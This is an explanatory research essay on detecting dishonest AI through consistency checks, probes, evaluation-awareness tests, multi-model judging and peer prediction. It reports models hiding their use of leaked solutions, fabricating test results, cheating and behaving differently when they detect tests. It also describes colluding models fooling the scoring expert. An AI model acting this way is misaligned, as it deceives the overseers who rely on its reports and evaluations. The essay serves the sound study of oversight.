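MASK can't catch a model that lies consistently, and a model might become something like that without intending to deceive. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes how this could happen.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The system is good at predicting what the camera will show, which requires it to keep track of what happens in the vault. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so the picture looks normal. The system may represent the theft internally, because the theft affects later events, but the people watching see nothing wrong.

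To find out what the system knows, its developers train a "reporter", a component that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions about the vault. They reward it for correct answers in cases where people know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well:

- A direct translator works out what the system knows and says it.
- A human simulator works out what a person looking at the camera would believe and says that.

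Both give the same answers when people understand what happened. They differ when someone has deceived the people watching, which is when the developers most need the truth.

The human simulator would pass the consistency checks discussed so far. When questioned, it says that the diamond is in the vault, that the vault is not empty and that the camera is working. These answers are consistent because they describe a possible world, the one a deceived person believes in. The simulator gives the same answers in a neutral setting and under pressure, so MASK would record a sincere but mistaken belief. A consistency check might expose a simulator of careless people, whose beliefs conflict, but not a simulator of a careful person.

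Whether the human simulator lies is debatable, since it may not aim to deceive anyone. But the belief MASK would record is not the one a supervisor needs, because the system uses different information to make its predictions.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work in the worst case, and for each method they considered, they could describe a situation in which it might fail. They don't claim that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. The next section discusses rewards, proposed by other researchers, that would favor honest reports.

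### Do stated reasons predict behaviour?

A tester can also compare a model's behaviour with its account of its own reasoning, which Pres and colleagues count among the self-descriptions that should agree with behaviour. This includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. If, according to this account, the answer rests on certain facts, changing other details shouldn't affect the answer.

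Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models, which are now old, mentioned it less often on the harder of the two question sets.

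This test requires no answer key or access to the model's internals. If adding the hint changes the answer, an explanation that omits the hint is incomplete. The omission may not be deliberate, though, since the model might not detect what influenced its answer, as people often don't.

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that the usual tests of whether a model's explanations are faithful measure self-consistency instead. An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. These tests check how the output changes when the input or the explanation is edited, so a model could pass because it is good at inventing explanations that fit its behaviour.

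In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described a different process, the school method of carrying the one. A test on altered numbers would mostly support that explanation, because carrying the one predicts the model's answer to any sum it gets right.

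Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. They still call it a measure of self-consistency, although it goes somewhat further than comparing outputs. Their argument is convincing about passed tests. A failed test can be more informative, because if a hint changed the answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation has left out one of the answer's causes, whatever the internal process was.

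A gap between explanation and process matters less if the explanation predicts behaviour in every situation the supervisor cares about, and more if the process is a decision to do harm. Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when readings of its internal activity suggested it had already decided. The company also found that the model could control the content of its written reasoning better than most earlier Claude models, and took this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become less useful for monitoring.

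A model's claims about its actions are easier to check than its claims about its reasons, because there is usually a record of the actions. Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done. On a set of tasks shared with older models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Omissions are much more common. In another test, Anthropic left the solutions to coding tasks where the model could find them. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. Its report can leave this out without contradicting the record, so a check for contradictions could miss it. The testers had to decide beforehand that users should know where a solution came from.

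A reader who sees only the model's account can easily miss even a plain contradiction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Claude Fable 5.2 in which the automatic graders reported cheating. The numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, which made a material difference to what its solution did. But the model's account was so plausible that the graders seemed to have made a mistake.

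### Looking for the belief inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal what it believes even if its outputs don't. A probe trained on that activity might detect that a model represents a heater as unsafe while it tells everyone that the heater is safe. This would distinguish a model that lies consistently from one that is mistaken. But the supervisor would first need evidence that the probe detects belief.

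In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that a probe meant to detect a model's beliefs can easily detect something else. They tested two earlier kinds of probe, one trained with labels and one found by contrast-consistent search. Probes that did well on simple statements often did badly on negated ones. A probe that correctly classifies "Paris is in France" as true but misclassifies "Paris is not in France" has probably learned a feature that usually accompanies truth in the training sentences.

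In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling an internal representation a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly correct about things the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: it respects logical relations, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
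- Use: the model relies on it when it produces its outputs.

A tester can check coherence from the probe's readings alone, given the rules of logic, but the human simulator's answers would also pass. Testing accuracy requires correct labels, and testing uniformity requires them in several subjects. To test use, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They shifted a model's activations along a direction associated with truth, which made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

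Such an experiment rules out features that accompany truth without affecting the output. It doesn't show that the model will use the same representation when it deceives someone. To show that, researchers need examples of deception in which they already know what the model believes.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using instructions to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested it on more realistic cases, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. The probe separated honest from deceptive replies with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 would be guessing. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. Despite these results, the researchers thought the probe was not yet reliable enough to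 serve as a defence against deception.

The human simulator makes validation harder. If every training label comes from a case that people understand, what is true always matches what people would believe, so a probe might learn to detect either one. To tell which it learned, researchers need examples where the model correctly represents a fact that a person in the situation would get wrong, and they need to know that fact themselves.

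Researchers can create such examples by training the knowledge into a model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained probes on the correct contexts and tested whether the probes still found the right answer when the prompt included "Bob". The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is good evidence that a model can keep a correct representation while giving a wrong answer. But a model that learned to deceive on its own might represent the truth differently from one trained to imitate Bob.

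Anthropic recently used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In one conversation, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively in its test runs. The model could not run code in that conversation, so anyone who knew this could tell that the report was false. According to the tool, the model was making up a story about an experiment it had never run.

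If that reading is correct, the model knew its statement was false, so it lied. But a tool trained to produce plausible descriptions could, like the human simulator, write what an informed reader would conclude from the conversation. A good test would use cases where the conversation suggests one belief and researchers have independent evidence that the model holds another. The Mythos 5.1 examples also can't show how common such lying is, because most came from conversations that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

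### Systems that respond to being tested

All these comparisons assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. A model that recognises tests could answer honestly only during them, and a supervisor who compared those answers would find nothing wrong.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this problem. A test can observe only a finite set of interactions. The model's policy, written π(a | h, z), is the probability that it takes action a after the interaction h when it also sees signs z, which might include the wording of its instructions. The model is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs that carry information about whether a test is under way. A model can meet this definition without having any thought like "this is a test", for example because it copes badly with unfamiliar wording.

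The main theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes only a finite part of the model's possible behaviour.
- The model's policy can depend on signs of a test.
- Two different hypotheses about the model's alignment predict the same behaviour in the test but different behaviour elsewhere.

So no test of this kind can show which of the two hypotheses is true. If the policies match on every interaction and every sign that can occur in the test, each possible transcript has the same probability under both. Good behaviour therefore identifies only a class of systems that act alike under test, and some of them may act badly elsewhere. Asking more questions of the same kind or comparing the answers with each other doesn't help.

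The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption, which already states that two systems match in the test and differ elsewhere. This could be true of any finite test, with or without evaluation awareness, but evaluation awareness gives a reason to take the assumption seriously. A tester could otherwise hope that behaviour in a varied sample of situations would carry over to similar ones. If a system can detect that it is being tested, the difference between testing and use may itself change its behaviour.

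Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One version avoids lava in all conditions, and another takes risky shortcuts when there are few guardrails. In the tests, guardrails always mark the safe bridge. Over 100,000 test runs, the safe version failed 0.009% of the time and the dangerous version 0.008%, so the dangerous version looked slightly safer. When guardrails were present only half the time, the safe version failed 0.024% of the time and the dangerous version 48.4%.

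In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a real language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on about 1,500 examples to print one harmless label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in use. On new questions with the same instructions, it printed the expected label every time. An evaluator who saw only its responses to the evaluation instructions would have found perfect compliance and no trace of the other behaviour.

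When given paraphrased instructions, the model printed the expected label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and in two thirds of cases it printed neither label. It had apparently learned to react to particular words rather than to testing in general. Paraphrasing would still have helped the evaluator little, because the model never printed the label for ordinary use under the paraphrased test instructions. The evaluator would have seen that the model was unreliable but not learned how it behaved outside the test.

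The experiment shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training methods. It doesn't show how often this happens by accident, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that good behaviour in a test implies deception.

The paper also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ. Let V be the largest difference, between testing and use, in the probability of any behaviour, and let I be the information that the signs carry about which situation the model is in, measured with natural logarithms. If testing and use are equally likely, then

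V ≤ √(2 · I).

Suppose the signs would let a model guess its situation correctly 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. I is then about 0.02, and no behaviour can be more than 20 percentage points more likely in one situation than in the other. If the signs reveal the situation completely, I is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18, which sets no limit because V can't exceed 1. Making tests resemble real use therefore helps, but an evaluator needs examples of real use to measure the resemblance.

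The resemblance seems to be poor at present. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a limit on what a model could do with the information, whether or not the model uses it.

Estimates of how common evaluation awareness is depend on where researchers look for it. During the training of Mythos 5.1, a rater model checked for reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It found such reasoning in most episodes of long coding tasks at the start of training, and in about 5% of episodes in alignment-related environments by the end. These figures cover only what Mythos 5.1 wrote. In one audit, it talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. Internal readings described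 the conversation as a graded exercise long before the model's visible reasoning briefly mentioned that it might be a test.

Figures based on internal readings are higher. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the rates Anthropic reported for its automated audits. These rates count conversations in which a judge model linked the audited model's internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the audited model made.

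| Model | Share of audit conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The direction isn't obvious. The internal readings of Mythos 5.1 included cases in which the model behaved well while it privately took the situation for a test. They also included cases in which it decided that the environment was fake and then took an action that nobody had authorised. Awareness can therefore make a model look worse than it would be in real use as well as better.

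Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests about blackmail and other crimes from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes. The model's output had often mentioned that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

One way to measure the effect is to vary how obvious it is that the model is being tested. peralice gave models a task on which they could cheat, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment.

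This comparison is also a consistency check, and it shows that Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it is told about a test. It doesn't establish how often the model cheats in real use. The model may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line, so the 34% cheating rate in those runs could be too low. Using that rate as an estimate for real use assumes the model believed the task was real, which the rate alone can't show.

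## Checking several models against one another

Thirty samples from one model can all repeat the same misconception, because they come from the same training. A second model, trained differently, may not share the misconception, in which case the two models' answers will conflict. A supervisor who compares the two models is still only checking consistency, because nobody has checked the second model's answers either.

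Developers rely on such comparisons a great deal. They often have one language model grade another's work, and some proposals for supervising very capable systems have models debate each other. How much this helps depends on how often both models make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, speak of false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

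FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 2.5%, five times as many. In the worst case, the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so both accept 5% and comparing them catches none of the better model's errors.

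### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Picking wrong options at random would give 33% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

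Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree a lot simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to one another, and question difficulty explained little of this increase.

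A model that grades another model's answers tends to accept mistakes that it would make itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% compared to 41% for the small Qwen model.

The models in both studies are now old. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three newer Claude models on graduate-level science questions. On the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, GPT-4.1 picked the same wrong option as Haiku 4.5 in 10 of 15 cases, as Sonnet 4.6 in 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 in 6 of 12. Chance would produce a match in 27% to 38% of cases. These are too few cases to show whether the similarity is still growing as models improve.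 Some of the shared errors may also be errors in the answer key, which gives B for one question that all four models answered with D.

Tan and colleagues found a lower rate than these, with a Llama model repeating only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors. But their rate includes questions that the Llama model got right, while the rates above include only questions that both models got wrong. Their questions also had no answer options, so there were many more ways to be wrong.

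Larger panels help less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. For nine judges and the measured φ of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

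The nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 290 of these, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same quality would be right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. A supervisor looking for disagreement would have missed the 29 unanimous errors. All nine judges were also wrong on another 22 items, but there they split between the two wrong labels, so a supervisor would have noticed the disagreement.

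Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole panel fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. This is consistent with a pattern in which either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, so they never all fail together. It is also consistent with a pattern in which either one or all three are wrong, and all three fail on a quarter of the questions.

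Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failures for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted. No method of choosing among the models' answers could get those problems right. The models needn't all have given the same wrong answer, though. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 models it tested missed, and the share of models that picked the most popular wrong option varied from about 23% to 100%.

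Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce false agreement in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They studied 15 open models from five families, using probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

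The formula for false agreement helps explain why. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%. A supervisor who accepts a weaker second model for variety may therefore get more false agreement.

### Contradictions that two models share

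A tester can detect some false agreement between models without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two opposite statements, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they have both accepted a falsehood.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, they both accept the true statement too. From these six, the tester can prove that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model rejected the true statement, so the tester cannot tell from the verdicts that the statement both accepted was the false one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the same unlabelled verdicts can raise this lower bound without extra assumptions.

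The test of the method used three sets of questions about texts and corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. Depending on the set, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the contradictions gave a lower bound of 2% to 11% on that rate. The lower bound is close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves, however many errors they share.

A classifier trained on labelled examples of false agreement did find more of it, with an AUROC of 0.82 on questions like those it had trained on but only about 0.65 on new question sets. The classifier worked as well when it read one model's internal activity as when it read both models'.

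### Alarms from disagreeing judges

When two judges disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into a way of supervising judges without an answer key. The method starts from the possible scorecards for a single judge. In the earlier example of a judge who calls four of ten items a and six b, these totals cut the scorecards from 286 to 35 in two steps. The judge can't have been right about more than four a's or more than six b's, which leaves 210. The numbers must also add up, since every wrong b is really an a:

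number of a's in the key = correct a's + (6 − correct b's).

The 35 solutions to this equation include one in which all ten answers are right and the key has four a's, and one in which all ten are wrong and the key has six.

Now add a second judge who calls seven items a and three b. The totals differ by three, so the judges disagree on at least three items. Between them they have made at least three errors, and one of them has made at least two. They can't both score above 80%. In general, if two judges disagree on D of N items,

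the lower of their two accuracies ≤ 1 − D / 2N.

Comparing the judges item by item gives a tighter limit than comparing totals. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives the example of two judges that have identical totals but disagree on every item. Comparing totals would reveal no problem, but at least one judge must be wrong on at least half the items.

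An alarm compares such limits with a requirement set by the user, for instance that every judge be at least 90% accurate. It goes off if no possible answer key would let all the judges meet the requirement. If the test has a correct answer key, the alarm gives no false positives, because the correct key is one of the possible keys. The alarm doesn't show which judge has failed, and it can miss many failures, since two judges that give the same wrong answers never set it off.

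Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates the alarm with 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbots' replies and picks the better one or calls a tie. The two graders are GPT-4 and the benchmark's creators. They disagreed on nine items, so at least one grader made five or more errors. The creators made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 10, according to an answer key based on the votes of other human experts.

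The published alarm has a separate requirement for each kind of item. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, the graders' totals prove that they can't both be more than 50% right on the a's, the b's and the ties, and the other paper puts the limit at 46%. This seems to be a mistake, because some answer key lets both graders do better.

| | a | b | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible answer key | 6 | 15 | 4 |
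| Creators' verdicts | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4's verdicts | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Most the creators can have right | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 | 4 of 4 |
| Most GPT-4 can have right | 4 of 6 | 15 of 15 | 3 of 4 |

With this key, which also fits the published counts of how often the graders agreed, both graders could be at least two thirds right on every kind, so the totals justify an alarm only if the user requires more than two thirds. Against the experts' key, the creators were right on 25% of the a's and GPT-4 on 14% of the ties. Both graders therefore failed the 50% requirement, but a correctly calculated alarm would not have gone off.

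Comparing judges also fails to reveal shared errors when the judges give scores instead of labels. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality of a reply, plus an error c that all judges share, plus an error of the judge's own. Subtracting one judge's score from another's cancels c, but averaging all the scores leaves it in full. If every judge overrates confident writing by two points, they can agree perfectly on a confident reply and all score it two points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that the scores and their disagreement can't identify a shared error without an external anchor or further assumptions.

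### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

The methods so far take the models' answers as given. Peer prediction instead tries to give each participant a reason to answer honestly, by scoring its answers against those of others. Economists developed it for surveys and reviews that nobody can check. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, in which people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer earns

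log(share who gave it / average share that people predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. If 30% of people admit to shoplifting and the average prediction was 20%, admitting it earns log 1.5, or about 0.41. A further term rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people who have done something expecting it to be more common than other people expect, so that the honest answer is the one they think will turn out surprisingly common. A year later, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed paying a reviewer according to how well their review helps to predict someone else's.

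Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and each round has three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer gets a score.
- The target is a participant whose answer someone has to predict.
- The expert, a separate model, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer.

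The source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer),

where P is the probability that the expert assigns. If the source's answer raises this probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns log 2.5, or 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. All the participants take turns as source and target. In practice, the expert first reads a few earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show it how the two relate.

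The main theorem assumes that the participants and experts share a prior, so they agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. No other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. The expected score equals the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The proof relies on this equality and on the fact that distorting an answer can't increase the mutual information.

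Models with different training are unlikely to share a prior exactly, so Qiu and colleagues also prove a version for differing priors. It assumes that the priors of participants and experts are random draws from one population and that the differences between them are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. With moderate differences (I₀ + L₀ = 2 in the paper's notation), four possible answers and 95% certainty that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying, the theorem requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Fewer may well be enough in practice, but we can conclude little from the theorem about an experiment with four participants and one expert.

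The argument therefore depends largely on experiments. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over answers with low ones. The only expert was a model with 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The result is impressive for such a weak supervisor, but only one of the four participants that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive.

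They also found that deception was easier to detect when the gap in size between participants and expert was larger. Direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked at a ratio of over 100. Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out the target's answer alone, so the source's answer makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more.

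The pattern is less regular in the detailed results. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest version of Qwen2.5-3B a higher score than the deceptive version on 80% of questions. Qwen2.5-3B, as the expert for Qwen2.5-7B, did so on only 44%, which is worse than guessing. Yet Qwen2.5-7B got 81% with participants much smaller than itself.

The choice of expert also affects accuracy. Across individual answers, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Qiu and colleagues reply that such correlations are always low when one variable is binary, and that the correlation is 0.50 when they average over subjects. This explains why the correlations are small but not why one is negative. They recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method needs some outside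 evidence.

### Lies, codes and misconceptions in common

Honest reporting is only one equilibrium. Suppose participants answer a yes/no question, yes and no are equally common, and any two participants' private answers match 80% of the time. An expert who knows this gives the target's answer a probability of 50% before seeing the source's answer, then 80% if the source's answer matches it and 20% if it conflicts.

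| What the participants do | A participant's expected score |
|---|---|
| All report honestly | 0.19 |
| One reverses its answers and the others are honest | −0.64 for the one |
| All reverse their answers | 0.19 |
| All say yes every time, as the expert expects | 0 |
| All say yes every time, but the expert expects honesty | 0.47 |
| All honestly report beliefs that are mostly false | 0.19 |

The theorem shows that a participant who lies alone cannot gain. If everyone always says yes and the expert expects it, nobody can gain by switching to honesty, so this is an equilibrium too, though a worse one than honesty. But until the expert notices the collusion, it earns a higher reward than honesty. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it applies only to experts who have adapted to what the participants do.

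Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't extend to collusion, and they ran preliminary tests with four participants. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored lower than honest ones when only one of the four was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed with three. Each deceptive participant was instructed to write convincing falsehoods, but they had no plan to tell the same ones, so deliberate collusion could be harder to detect.

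Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three honest and three deceptive participants from three model families to check whether the method just rewards resemblance to the majority. Small experts again did better, which makes resemblance a less likely explanation, but the result doesn't address deceivers who coordinate.

If all the participants adopt a common code in which yes and no are swapped, each answer reveals as much about the others as before, so everyone's score stays the same. The theorem allows this because it shows only that honesty is at least as good as any other equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues don't discuss such swaps. A pretrained expert has learned the usual meanings of yes and no from human text, so it will probably favor those meanings, but it could also learn the code from the earlier answers it reads.

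Models might also coordinate by reporting what a human would believe, like the human simulator described under honesty. If several models imitate the same careful person, their answers could match more closely than their own beliefs do, earning them higher scores than honest models. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes that a model can only report its private answer or a distortion of it.

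Models that share a sincere misconception can give the same wrong answer without coordinating. If every model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, saying so is honest, and it predicts the other answers very well. A model with the correct belief may lose points by answering "Canberra". Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can teach the expert where others will go wrong. A long answer that mentions the popular mistake might do this, but the single word "Canberra" would not.

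Their results by subject fit this worry. Across models and subjects, average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (correlation 0.80) and physics (0.75), where participants can work out an answer by reasoning. In the humanities, scores and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so more accurate participants tended to get lower scores.

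## Training a model to be consistent

Peer prediction can turn agreement between models into a reward for training them. Developers can do the same with almost any consistency check, and nobody has to write correct answers. A high consistency score may mean that a model knows the answer, but after this training, the model could be giving the same answer every time only because it was rewarded for doing so.

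Many patterns of answers can get a perfect score for consistency, as with the 2ⁿ consistent labelings of n statements. For example, a model can get a perfect score on a multiple-choice test with repeated sampling by always choosing the first option. Training changes a model in small steps that each raise the score a little, so the model tends to end at a consistent pattern that is close to its existing behavior or simple to learn, whether or not that pattern is correct.

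### The case for consistency training

Developers normally train a model on one answer at a time, by giving it an example to imitate or a reward. Pres and colleagues argue that this misses faults such as sycophancy, which are relations between answers. They propose adding a term that scores several answers together, so that training maximizes

L(θ) + λ · E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for how well the model does in ordinary training. φ is the consistency score introduced earlier, E is the average over the answers the model might give, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

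Some of their objectives compare ordinary answers. In one example, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan and should then reject every statement that contradicts this. Such training can spread an error. Taishō succeeded Meiji in 1912, so a model that made its other beliefs consistent with the false claim would have to deny that Taishō reigned.

Other objectives compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour, and training can change either one to fit the other. For example, developers could ask a model to write a prompt that would make it break one of its own rules, then try the prompt on the same model. If the prompt works, the model has correctly predicted a weakness, and the developers can use the prompt to train that weakness away.

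Pres and colleagues think this is practical because judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer. They acknowledge that training for calibration still requires someone to mark answers right or wrong, and that a model could score well on consistency while giving useless answers, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They therefore advise against training on consistency alone. They recommend combining it with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or adding it at the end with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the formula, L rules out the useless solutions, and it usually relies on outside evidence such as human examples or rewards for correct answers.

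They also concede that consistent behaviour and explanations don't guarantee honesty. Strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, and a model with bad aims could use that picture to anticipate oversight. They don't consider this decisive, because they expect a model that describes itself reliably to be easier to audit. That seems right, but auditors can compare the descriptions only with the behaviour they see.

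### Teaching a model to ignore a user's opinion

A remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" can change a model's answer to a factual question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to answer as if the remark weren't there. They used pairs of prompts: a clean prompt with only the question, and a wrapped one that adds the user's opinion. They compared two methods:

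- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped one.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity. It reduces the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, over the stretch of text with which both of them end.

The test used MMLU, the broad exam mentioned under calibration. In the table, resistance is how often a model avoids the wrong answer the user suggests, and knowledge is its accuracy on the unmodified questions.

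| Model | Resistance: before, BCT, ACT | Knowledge: before, BCT, ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7%, 64.0% | 61.0%, 61.6%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0%, 82.4% | 76.9%, 78.7%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0%, 73.3% | 65.9%, 66.0%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5%, 80.1% | 81.4%, 82.3%, 83.3% |
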